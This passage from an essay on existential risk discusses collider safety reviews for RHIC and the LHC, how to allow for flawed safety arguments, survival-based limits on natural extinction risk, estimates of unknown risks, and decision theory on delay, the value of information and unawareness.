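| The Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Not applicable |

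Jaffe and colleagues favoured the strongest lunar limit because they expected strangelets to form more easily at low energies and thought iron nearly as suitable as gold for producing them. Both judgements are reasonable physics, but someone who wants evidence from exactly the conditions at RHIC gets much less reassurance.

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised how the reviewers had described their limits. In the first version of their review, they said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his co-authors claimed that their limit, a 1 in 50 million chance per decade, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million decades, so their limit is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time. The reviewers withdrew their reassuring descriptions and said they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.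 Kent accepted this as a scientific correction, but he objected that the government had authorised the experiment partly because of the original version.

Kent also warned against treating a limit as an estimate. The table's figure of 60,000 deaths means only that the Moon's survival, on those assumptions, cannot rule out a risk that large. Nobody expected that many deaths. He argued that people should agree in advance on how small a risk of catastrophe must be to be acceptable. By his calculation, a threshold consistent with existing radiation policy would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations.

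### Only survivors can look back

The RHIC reviewers also missed that the cosmic-ray argument is subject to the survivors' bias Torres describes. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if vacuum decay typically destroyed a region of space every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would see no sign of it in their past.

Earth's survival alone can't show that these disasters are rare, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. For strangelets and black holes, researchers can correct for this bias by studying other planets and stars, since people would still be here if one of those had been destroyed. Vacuum decay is harder to assess because the bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming and survive.

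Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, and a region lasts an average time τ. The chance that a region survives until time t is e^(−t/τ). The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, although many habitable planets formed earlier. If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 20 times as likely to last 6 billion years as 9 billion, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. The Earth's late formation is evidence that τ is long. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, which limits the natural risk to about one in a billion a year.

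The RHIC review suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. Tegmark and Bostrom combined the two figures and calculated that the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion a year, which they called reassuringly small.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about most catastrophes. A strangelet that passed through this part of space before the solar system existed would not have stopped the Earth from forming later. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for finding loopholes in their first version, and their revised argument uses the formation date only where other planets and stars cannot provide a limit, as with vacuum decay. But Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. He said it would be only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, which would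 make the limit one in 10 billion. He also did not think that even one in a trillion was clearly small enough when the whole future was at stake.

The RHIC review contained a mistake that nobody corrected until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected argument still supports the view that RHIC was safe, but the episode shows that several very able physicists can check an argument about the end of the world and miss a gap in its logic.

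### Black holes at the LHC

The black-hole question reopened after the RHIC review had apparently settled it. Jaffe and colleagues had called strong gravitational effects in colliders "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But some theorists proposed that space has extra dimensions, which could make gravity much stronger at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to dismiss black holes. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, might therefore make microscopic black holes.

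In 2008 CERN's management commissioned a new review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth since it formed. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a black hole created by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay inside it. The reviewers answered this objection with several arguments.

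The argument starts from Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation and shrink. A microscopic one should vanish before reaching the walls of the detector. Most physicists accept this prediction, but nobody has observed the radiation directly. If the prediction were wrong and the black holes lasted, most of them would carry an electric charge. Billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped and built up inside the Earth and the Sun without doing any visible harm.

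These arguments rule out danger from all black holes except any that are both stable and neutral. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even those. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones. If they grew too slowly to destroy the stars, the Earth would be safe for billions of years.

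By then physicists also had measurements from RHIC, whose collisions produced particles in the proportions expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. That is far too hot for strangelets to form easily. Ellis and colleagues argued that the LHC would be even less likely to make them. Each collider thus provides evidence about the safety of the next, but only after people have taken the risk of running the earlier one.

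The LHC review is much stronger than the RHIC review, but four of its five authors worked at CERN. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a good reason to follow Kent's advice and include experts with no stake in the experiment.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ellis and his co-authors gave no probability of disaster. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). But the chance of a mistake in the calculation behind such a number is far greater than the number itself.

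Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think the catastrophe is unlikely and give that a chance of one in a thousand too. The sum is then

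(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶.

The total is just over one in a million. The possibility that the argument is wrong contributes a thousand times as much to it as the risk given in the report, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰ instead.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation by Dar and his co-authors had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%.

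Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin used sound physics for his time when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, is the most worrying example because the designers were experts who knew the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. The designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that contributed most of the energy, according to Ord and colleagues. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

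Castle Bravo does not show that the calculation about igniting the atmosphere was unreliable. The bomb's designers were trying to predict its yield accurately and were wrong by a factor of two to four. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that ignition could not happen, and their margin was much larger than that at any temperature a bomb could produce over a wide enough area. But leaving out an important reaction could have invalidated their argument too, so the later measurements at Oak Ridge are more valuable than a more precise calculation.

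The hardest number to choose in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues considered how low it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

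They may be too pessimistic here, because most mistakes in a safety argument would leave the world just as safe as before. Jaffe and colleagues said that finding a gap in the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any easier to produce. All four conditions would still have to hold. If each had an independent one in ten chance, the probability that they all held would be 0.01%, well below 0.15%. But physicists might be wrong about several of these conditions for the same reason, since their estimates rely on the same incomplete theory of strange matter.

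Extra uncertainty could lower most risk estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but less well for colliders, because people have described a mechanism by which running the machine could be worse than leaving it off.

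The best way to reduce the risk from a flawed safety argument is to find more than one argument. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when the arguments fail is one in a thousand, adding the second argument lowers the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a shared flaw that would defeat both, that flaw alone adds a risk of one in 10 million, and more arguments with the same weakness won't reduce it.

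Ord and colleagues praise the LHC review for using several arguments in this way. Some of these arguments share assumptions, though in one case this helps. Black holes would lose their charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If Hawking's theory were wrong, they would probably keep their charge, and the argument from the survival of the Earth and the Sun would apply to them. The evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars depends much less on Hawking's theory, so it adds a good deal of security.

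Physicists had that extra security only because similar collisions had already happened in nature in enormous numbers. People who want to rule out a danger from a new technology will often have no such record, as with mirror bacteria, which are not known to exist in nature.

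## How much danger remains unrecognised

Physicists could rule out some collider disasters because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions in nature. Humanity's long survival is similar evidence that natural dangers, including those nobody has identified, pose a low risk. Future technologies have no such record, so anyone estimating their unrecognised risk has to extrapolate from a few past discoveries.

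### What survival shows about natural dangers

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years to estimate an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes together. This limit includes the risk from unrecognised natural hazards, which adding up the known ones would leave out.

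If natural events cause extinction at a constant rate of μ a year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. The true rate is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, which by the same reasoning gives a probable limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord similarly puts total natural risk at not much more than 1 in 10,000 a century.

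Because the calculation doesn't require anyone to describe the hazards, it also covers natural dangers that human minds could never understand. Torres would dispute this, because survivorship bias could hide such dangers even if they were very common.

In 2002 Bostrom asked what people should expect to see if natural disasters often wiped out life on planets like the Earth. He wondered whether they should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are", but thought nobody yet had the theory to answer this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give roughly that answer. A species has to develop language, writing and science before it can estimate an extinction rate. Suppose that takes a million years on average, but natural disasters destroy a species after an average of only 1,000 years. The few species that still developed science would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so their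 scientists would look back on a very short past. A species with a past of 200,000 years probably doesn't face such a high risk.

In the simplest of their four models, science has a constant probability of arising at any time. Correcting for survivors' bias then raises the limit of 1 in 14,000 by a factor of at most about 1.2, and raises none of the limits by more than a factor of 2. The correction is much larger if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, so its survival until then would be no evidence about the risk.

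Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible. They note that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is reasonable evidence that the timing could vary, although making art is very different from dating fossils. But people in several parts of the world independently took up farming within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that outside conditions partly determined the timing.

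The fossil record of other species is a better check, because people could have existed whether or not most of those species died out. Even a high estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the 18 known mass extinctions are about 30 million years apart on average. These figures are consistent with the limits inferred from human survival. Torres is right that survival alone can mislead, but natural dangers common enough to threaten humanity soon should have left more traces in the fossil record of other species.

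The limit applies only to extinction, and only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A severe solar storm would hardly have affected people in the Stone Age, but it could do great harm to a society that depends on electricity. Modern travel could also make a natural disease more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have made that risk at least 14 times higher, and perhaps 870 times higher.

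Humanity's long survival is almost no evidence about the danger from new weapons. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. By that estimate, if one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. Searching for unknown natural hazards is therefore unlikely to uncover a large extinction risk, and most of the unrecognised danger probably comes from technology.

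### The list that scientists would have made in 1930

In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, and he thinks they would have missed most of the ones in his book. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because fission was not discovered until 1938, and engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering began decades later (Ord dates it to the 1960s, though most histories put it in the early 1970s). Nobody had built a computer, and scientists began to discuss the dangers of AI seriously only in the 1950s. Arrhenius had calculated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, but his idea gained support only in the 1960s, and warming was not widely seen as a danger until the 1980s. The scientists might well have left out asteroids too, because astronomers first found one that crosses the Earth's orbit in 1932.

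*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) extends the pattern into the future. In Ord's estimates for the next century, asteroids and volcanoes pose very little existential risk, nuclear war and climate change pose more, and engineered pandemics and AI pose the most. The most recently recognised risks therefore look the largest. If this continues, future technologies will bring worse dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Dickens finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident that it is correct.

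Torres similarly predicted in 2015 that the unintended effects of technology will become more devastating as technology becomes more powerful. Bostrom expects surprises because physicists keep discovering phenomena they did not expect. He adds that physicists do experiments because they don't know what will happen, and that a future experiment might combine conditions that have never occurred together in nature.

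But surprises are rarely catastrophic, and almost all of the many unexpected discoveries in physics were harmless. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, before they learned how to respond. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to assign some probability to unknown dangers, but it doesn't establish how much.

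Applying the 1930 example mechanically gives an impossible result. AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, which a 1930 list would have missed, account for about 86% of the risk in Ord's table, excluding his entry for unforeseen dangers. If today's list missed the same share, the foreseen risks, which add up to about 16%, would be only 14% of the total risk, and the total would exceed 100%.

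The comparison also mixes two periods. Ord's estimates begin around 2020, while the scientists of 1930 would have been listing dangers up to 2030, before most of the risk he expects from AI and engineered diseases. Nuclear war is the clearest example of a danger they would have missed in their own century. The example shows that a list can leave out something very important, but not how much is missing from today's list.

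### Whether newer risks are really larger

Older dangers may seem small only because people have had longer to observe them. Ord says that someone who considered the violence of asteroid impacts might think extinction quite likely, until they remembered that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. Nobody can use such a long record to lower their estimate of the risk from a new technology.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. After n centuries without a disaster, the rule puts the chance of one in the next century at 1 in n + 2. This gives about 1 in 2,000 for asteroids and 1 in 2 for a technology that has just appeared. These figures are not credible, but the rule would produce the pattern Dickens describes even if the two dangers were equally small.

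Dickens replies that present technology has no precedent, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. These near misses are good evidence that a nuclear war was fairly likely, but weaker evidence that it would have been an existential catastrophe.

Michael Aird, who keeps a database of estimates of existential risk, commented that people may later revise their estimates downwards even if today's are reasonable. If humanity gets through several decades with advanced AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, people in 2070 could conclude that these technologies are safer than they seemed in 2020. Aird adds that people once feared nuclear war partly for reasons that no longer warrant concern. He considers this weak evidence that newly discovered dangers tend to turn out smaller than first thought, just as the late discovery of nuclear winter is weak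 evidence that worse dangers remain undiscovered.

The pattern also depends on a short list with rather arbitrary divisions. The only entries above 1 in 1,000 in Ord's table are AI, engineered pandemics and two catch-all entries for unforeseen and other human-made risks, so among the dangers he names, the trend relies heavily on two figures. Splitting the risk from AI into five equally likely scenarios would make each 1 in 50, and no entry would then be larger than the one for unforeseen dangers. Discovery dates can be arbitrary too. Whether the danger of climate change was discovered before or after that of nuclear war depends on whether people count from the first calculation or from general recognition.

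A list of major risks also tends to leave out newly recognised dangers that turned out to be small. Bostrom excluded ten hazards, including supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and supervolcanoes, from his catalogue of sudden extinctions because he thought them too unlikely. Physicists raised the possibility of collider disasters only in the late twentieth century, and these are now among the smallest risks ever calculated. The trend would look much weaker if the list included every danger scientists have seriously considered.

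Stefan Schubert, another commenter, suggested that few dangers may be completely unknown, because Ord's categories are broad enough to cover most possibilities. Those categories might still contain unknown dangers, such as new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Dickens tried to draw up a complete classification and gave up after about a dozen categories. One of them was extinction through molecules that stop the machinery in living cells from working, which is too vague for anyone to estimate its probability.

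Whether a broad category is useful depends on what people want to do. Anyone who prevented a nuclear war in 1960 would also have prevented a nuclear winter, even without having heard of it. But someone storing food for the survivors would have needed to know that harvests might fail for years. Ord therefore told 80,000 Hours that people should think more open-endedly about extreme global warming, in case it could do harm through a quite different mechanism, as nuclear war could through nuclear winter.

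It is also hard to judge how complete a list of dangers is by comparing it with others. If two people independently listed ten dangers each and eight appeared on both lists, a standard statistical estimate would put the total number of dangers at 12 or 13. But people who write about existential risk have read one another's work, so their lists would overlap even if they had all missed the same dangers.

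### Whether people will be ready

According to Dickens, Ord's main reason for not making his estimate of unforeseen risk higher is that the world may be better at handling new technologies by the time they arrive. This is plausible, but governments may improve only because people worried about unknown dangers persuade them to. Aird distinguishes improvements that depend on people acting on that worry from those that would happen anyway. Only improvements that would happen anyway are a reason to do less now.

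Dickens himself is most persuaded by the objection that superintelligent AI would make dangers from later technologies matter less. A well-designed superintelligence might protect humanity from nearly every other danger, including unknown ones, while a badly designed one might take control of the future before those dangers arose. Dickens admits that some consideration nobody has thought of could matter even more.

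Dickens doubts that people can identify the dangers of future technology by thinking about possible sources of risk. Aird disagrees, because people identified the risks from advanced AI, nanotechnology and many engineered diseases this way before the technologies existed. These examples support early theory, as does the warning about mirror life. But they include only the risks people found, and nobody can count the ones they missed. Some of the dangers people described may also prove impossible, in which case finding them was not much of a success.

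### What the estimates are based on

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human activities at 1 in 30 over the next century. Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the Global Challenges Foundation gives 1 in 1,000 for "unknown consequences". The table compares these figures with both sources' other estimates for a century, which Dickens collected.

| Cause | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
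|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 770,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Engineered disease or synthetic biology | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | Between 0 and 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen or unknown dangers | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |

The estimates for unforeseen dangers differ by a factor of 33, but the estimates for supervolcanoes and engineered disease differ by a factor of more than 300. The figures for known risks are therefore not firm either.

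Ord's 1 in 30 is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. Pamlin and Armstrong support their category with arguments rather than a calculation. They describe it as many dangers that each seem extremely unlikely, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, or computer games so addictive that people die rather than stop playing. A hundred such dangers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would add up to about 0.1%. They argue against dismissing a danger because it sounds absurd, since many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous in the past. Their category is not limited to unrecognised risks, however, because people have already thought of sterilising pollutants and deadly games. Ord's estimate includes only dangers from human activities, so the two figures measure somewhat different things.

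Another way to estimate unknown risk is to subtract the known risks from the total. The total might come from the Doomsday argument, which treats each person as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. If humanity had a very long future, anyone alive today would be surprisingly early, so the argument raises the probability of an early end. Two commenters on Dickens's essay, Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, point out that any risk left after the subtraction must come from unknown dangers. But small errors in either estimate can change the remainder a lot. If the total is 10% and the known risks add up to 8%, unknown risks account for 2%. If the known risks are really 9%, unknown risks account for only 1%. Bostrom also thinks it would be a mistake to apply the Doomsday argument to humanity's actual situation.

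We might instead estimate the total risk from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, most civilisations at our level destroy themselves, perhaps through something no one on Earth has thought of. Stafforini adds that runaway AI could not explain the lack of signs, so this argument should shift some concern towards other dangers. This is presumably because the AI would itself spread and be visible. But Bostrom lists several past steps, such as the origin of life, that may have been improbable enough to explain it. Pamlin and Armstrong call estimates of this kind very speculative.

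Surveys of experts have not always covered unknown risks separately. In an informal survey at a 2008 Future of Humanity Institute conference in Oxford, participants put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* lists eight causes from the survey but has no entry for unforeseen dangers. In 2020, Aird knew of only two numerical estimates specifically for unknown risks, both in the table above.

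Those two estimates are not fully independent, because Ord and Armstrong both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Still, Ord puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, and Pamlin and Armstrong put it at 20 times. If either estimate is right, a project that reduced unforeseen risk by 1% would do more good than one that reduced the risk from nuclear war by 15%. But it would be very hard to tell whether a project had reduced unforeseen risk at all.

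## When waiting pays and when it is too late

Nobody can say very precisely how much danger remains unrecognised, so people have to decide what to postpone without good odds. Economists and philosophers understand fairly well when it is worth delaying a choice to learn more, but they are less sure what to do about a danger that nobody is investigating.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Flooding a wild valley to build a dam destroys the valley permanently, but planners who leave it alone this year can still build the dam next year. They overlook this difference if they compare only the expected benefits and costs of building now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that leaving such a place alone has extra value, which they called quasi-option value, if people expect to learn more about what the place is worth. The French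 economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, describes quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, can't undo the commitment, and can learn something while they wait. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results.

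Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of doing irreversible harm of 200 once people release it. Releasing it immediately is worth 20 − (0.1 × 200), which is 0. Now suppose research during the first period would settle whether the technology is dangerous. People who wait lose the first period's benefits but release the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The whole gain comes from acting on what they learn, because if they waited and learned nothing, releasing it in the second period would be worth −10, and they would do better to abandon it.

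If the harm were reversible, waiting would be a mistake. Suppose a dangerous version caused harm of only 20 in the first period, and people then noticed and withdrew it. Releasing the technology immediately would be worth 17 on average, compared with 9 for waiting.

Waiting can also be a mistake when the harm is irreversible but unlikely. With benefits of 10 per period and a harm of 200, holding the technology back is better than releasing it only if the chance of harm is above about 5.3%. This threshold falls as the harm grows. If the harm were a million, a chance of one in 100,000 would justify the delay. An existential catastrophe would be at least that much worse than losing a few years' benefits, so even a small chance of one can justify a pause if people will learn something useful during it.

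The same reasoning can count against protective work. The OECD points out that spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets, is often irreversible too. A government that builds a defence against the wrong danger won't get its money back, so it may do better to wait until it knows more. This partly supports Ord's advice to postpone specialised work. But a wasted defence budget is a limited loss, so there is usually less reason to delay a defence than to delay the danger itself.

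### Delaying the release rather than the research

*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives over time whatever people decide to do with the land. This is a fair assumption for a valley that ecologists are studying anyway, but a poor one for a catastrophic risk that hardly anyone is working on. If nobody does the research, people who delay a technology will know no more at the end of the delay than they did at the start.

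Quasi-option value is therefore a reason to postpone exposure while research continues. People can easily misuse it as a reason to postpone the research too, but then they give up the benefits without learning anything.

The research also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but detects the danger only half the time. It will give an all-clear in 95% of cases, and in about one in 19 of those the technology will still be dangerous. Releasing the technology after an all-clear is then worth 10 − (200/19), or about −0.5, so people would do better to withhold it whatever the research finds, and the research is worth nothing to them. If the research detects the danger with probability d, it is worth 19d − 10 when d is above about 53%, and nothing otherwise.

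Research is worth more if it finishes before the technology is ready, because then nobody has to give up the technology's benefits while waiting for the answer. The table compares the two cases.

| Chance that research detects the danger | Worth if it finishes before the technology is ready | Worth if people must wait one period for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 9 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 0 |
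| 25% | 4.5 | 0 |

Early research that detects only half of all dangers is worth as much here as perfect research that arrives a period late. This is quite a strong argument for starting early, but it assumes that people can do useful work before the technology exists. If they understand the problem so poorly that their research would detect only 40% of dangers, it is worth 7.2, and they would do better to wait for perfect research. Ord's point about nearsightedness and Bostrom's about the safety windfall are both reasons to expect early research to be somewhat worse, but with these numbers, starting early is still better unless it more than halves the chance of detecting the danger.

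When people can learn about a technology only by using it, a small trial may be the best choice. If they could release the technology at one-hundredth of full scale, with one-hundredth of the benefit and harm, the trial's expected harm would exceed its expected benefit by 0.1. If the trial also settled the question, it would be worth 9. But many of the dangers that worry people most can't be scaled down. A single bacterium that reproduces in the wild may do as much damage as a thousand, which is why nobody has proposed a small outdoor trial of mirror life.

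### Why free information should not hurt

In the table, poor research has a value of zero, never less. This follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under this theorem, someone who gets free information before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses without it.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the amount that choosing action j contributes to expected value in the cases where an experiment gives result k. Without the experiment, a person has to choose one action for all the cases. After the experiment, they can choose the best action for each result. The theorem then follows from

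Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Choosing an action separately for each research result can't be worse than choosing one action for all of them, because a person could still choose the same action every time. The two approaches are equally good only if the same action is best whatever the result. This happens when people have to wait a period for research that detects half of all dangers, because withholding the technology is best after both an alarm and an all-clear.

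Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from its jockey's name alone, or from everything known about the race. Both figures may be correct for the evidence behind them, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Torsell shows that others had answered this much earlier. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a similar theorem in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

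In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines what the proof assumes. The proof assumes that getting the information takes no time, money or other resources, and that people update their beliefs properly and then choose the best action. It also assumes that making the observation doesn't change the facts that determine how well each action turns out.

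Research into created dangers can fail this last condition. An astronomer who measures an asteroid's orbit doesn't change its path, but a biologist who identifies a deadly virus and publishes its genome changes the chance that someone will release it. Suppose research with a benefit of 9 has a 1% chance of leaking and helping someone do harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10, so people would be better off without the research. Good's theorem therefore supports studying revealed dangers much more clearly than studying created ones.

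### When the list has gaps

Good's proof also begins with a complete list of possibilities, which someone facing an unrecognised risk doesn't have. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know which number will come up but knows what all the numbers are. Early industrialists could not have assigned any probability to global warming, because they were not considering it.

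*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) compares the benefit of learning that something is possible with the benefit of learning whether it is true. Quiggin gives a simple example in a 2013 working paper with the same title. Two states of the world are equally likely (for instance, a town might face either a flood or a drought), and someone who prepares entirely for the right one receives 2.

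If the town's leaders have thought only of floods, they prepare only for a flood. They receive 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1. If they are aware of both dangers but don't know which is coming, they spread their preparations and receive some amount y, between 1 and 2, in either case. If they also find out which is coming, they receive 2. Becoming aware of the drought is therefore worth y − 1, and finding out which disaster is coming is worth a further 2 − y. The two values always add up to 1, so finding out which disaster is coming adds less when awareness is worth more.

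How the total divides depends on the cost of covering the second danger. If every pound for wells must come out of the budget for flood walls, y is 1, and knowing only that droughts can happen is worth nothing. If a warehouse built for floods can also store water for almost nothing, y is close to 2, and that knowledge accounts for nearly all of the total. For a catastrophic risk, this suggests that discovering a new danger is most useful on its own when society has general resources it can easily redirect. When a defence is expensive and specialised, people also need to learn how likely the danger is.

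People can't use Quiggin's calculation to work out how much they lose because of possibilities they have overlooked, since it requires the full list of possibilities. Only an onlooker who has that list, or the same person later, could do the calculation.

*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that unawareness can also make accurate information harmful. In that paper, the harm arises because people misread what their own changing awareness reveals to them. It can also arise more simply. Suppose the technology in the earlier example also has a 6% chance of causing harm of 200 in a way nobody has thought of. Researchers correctly rule out the danger they know about, so people release the technology and gain 10 in benefits, but the expected harm is 12. Without the researchers' finding, they would have had no good reason to release it. Chemists' models gave similar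 false reassurance about the ozone layer over Antarctica.

### Leaving room for surprises

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can take their own unawareness into account even though they can't say what they have missed. They count someone as aware of a possibility only if that person could include it in the decision without more evidence or reflection, so unawareness includes absent-mindedness as well as ignorance of science. They think people should expect gaps in their awareness when a situation is new or complicated, particularly if similar situations have produced surprises.

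One of their examples is a conservationist in Australia in the 1920s who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth to eat it. She wonders whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants instead. In the real case the moth worked, but some later introductions of this kind ended badly.

Steele and Stefánsson recommend adding "something else" to the list, an entry they call a subjective catch-all. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Even if it looked better than the alternative in every outcome a policymaker could describe, she could reasonably reject it if she thought the outcomes she couldn't describe were likely enough and bad enough.

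Suppose the outcomes she can describe have a total probability of 90% and are worth, on average, 10 more than doing without geoengineering. If she gives the catch-all the remaining 10%, she should refuse geoengineering when she expects the catch-all to be more than 90 worse than doing without. She can't calculate the catch-all's value from a model. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at past experience, and say she might judge the catch-all to be bad because unforeseen results of major technological changes have often disrupted nature and society. This is sensible, but another policymaker could choose different historical cases and reach the opposite answer. Both would also have to consider that unchecked warming may bring surprises too.

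They also propose that when people expect to become more aware, their present beliefs should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to have later. If a policymaker is sure that she will think worse of geoengineering once she understands it better, she should think worse of it now. So expecting bad news is not a reason to wait. Waiting is useful when the news could be good or bad and might change what people do.

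Philosophers disagree about how well ordinary probability theory can handle possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the theory needs no amendment, because becoming more aware just means dividing a vague possibility into more precise ones. Steele and Stefánsson think that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. On either view, somebody has to decide how much weight to give to possibilities not yet identified. Extra time will help with that decision only if people use it to look for them.

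### The Collingridge dilemma

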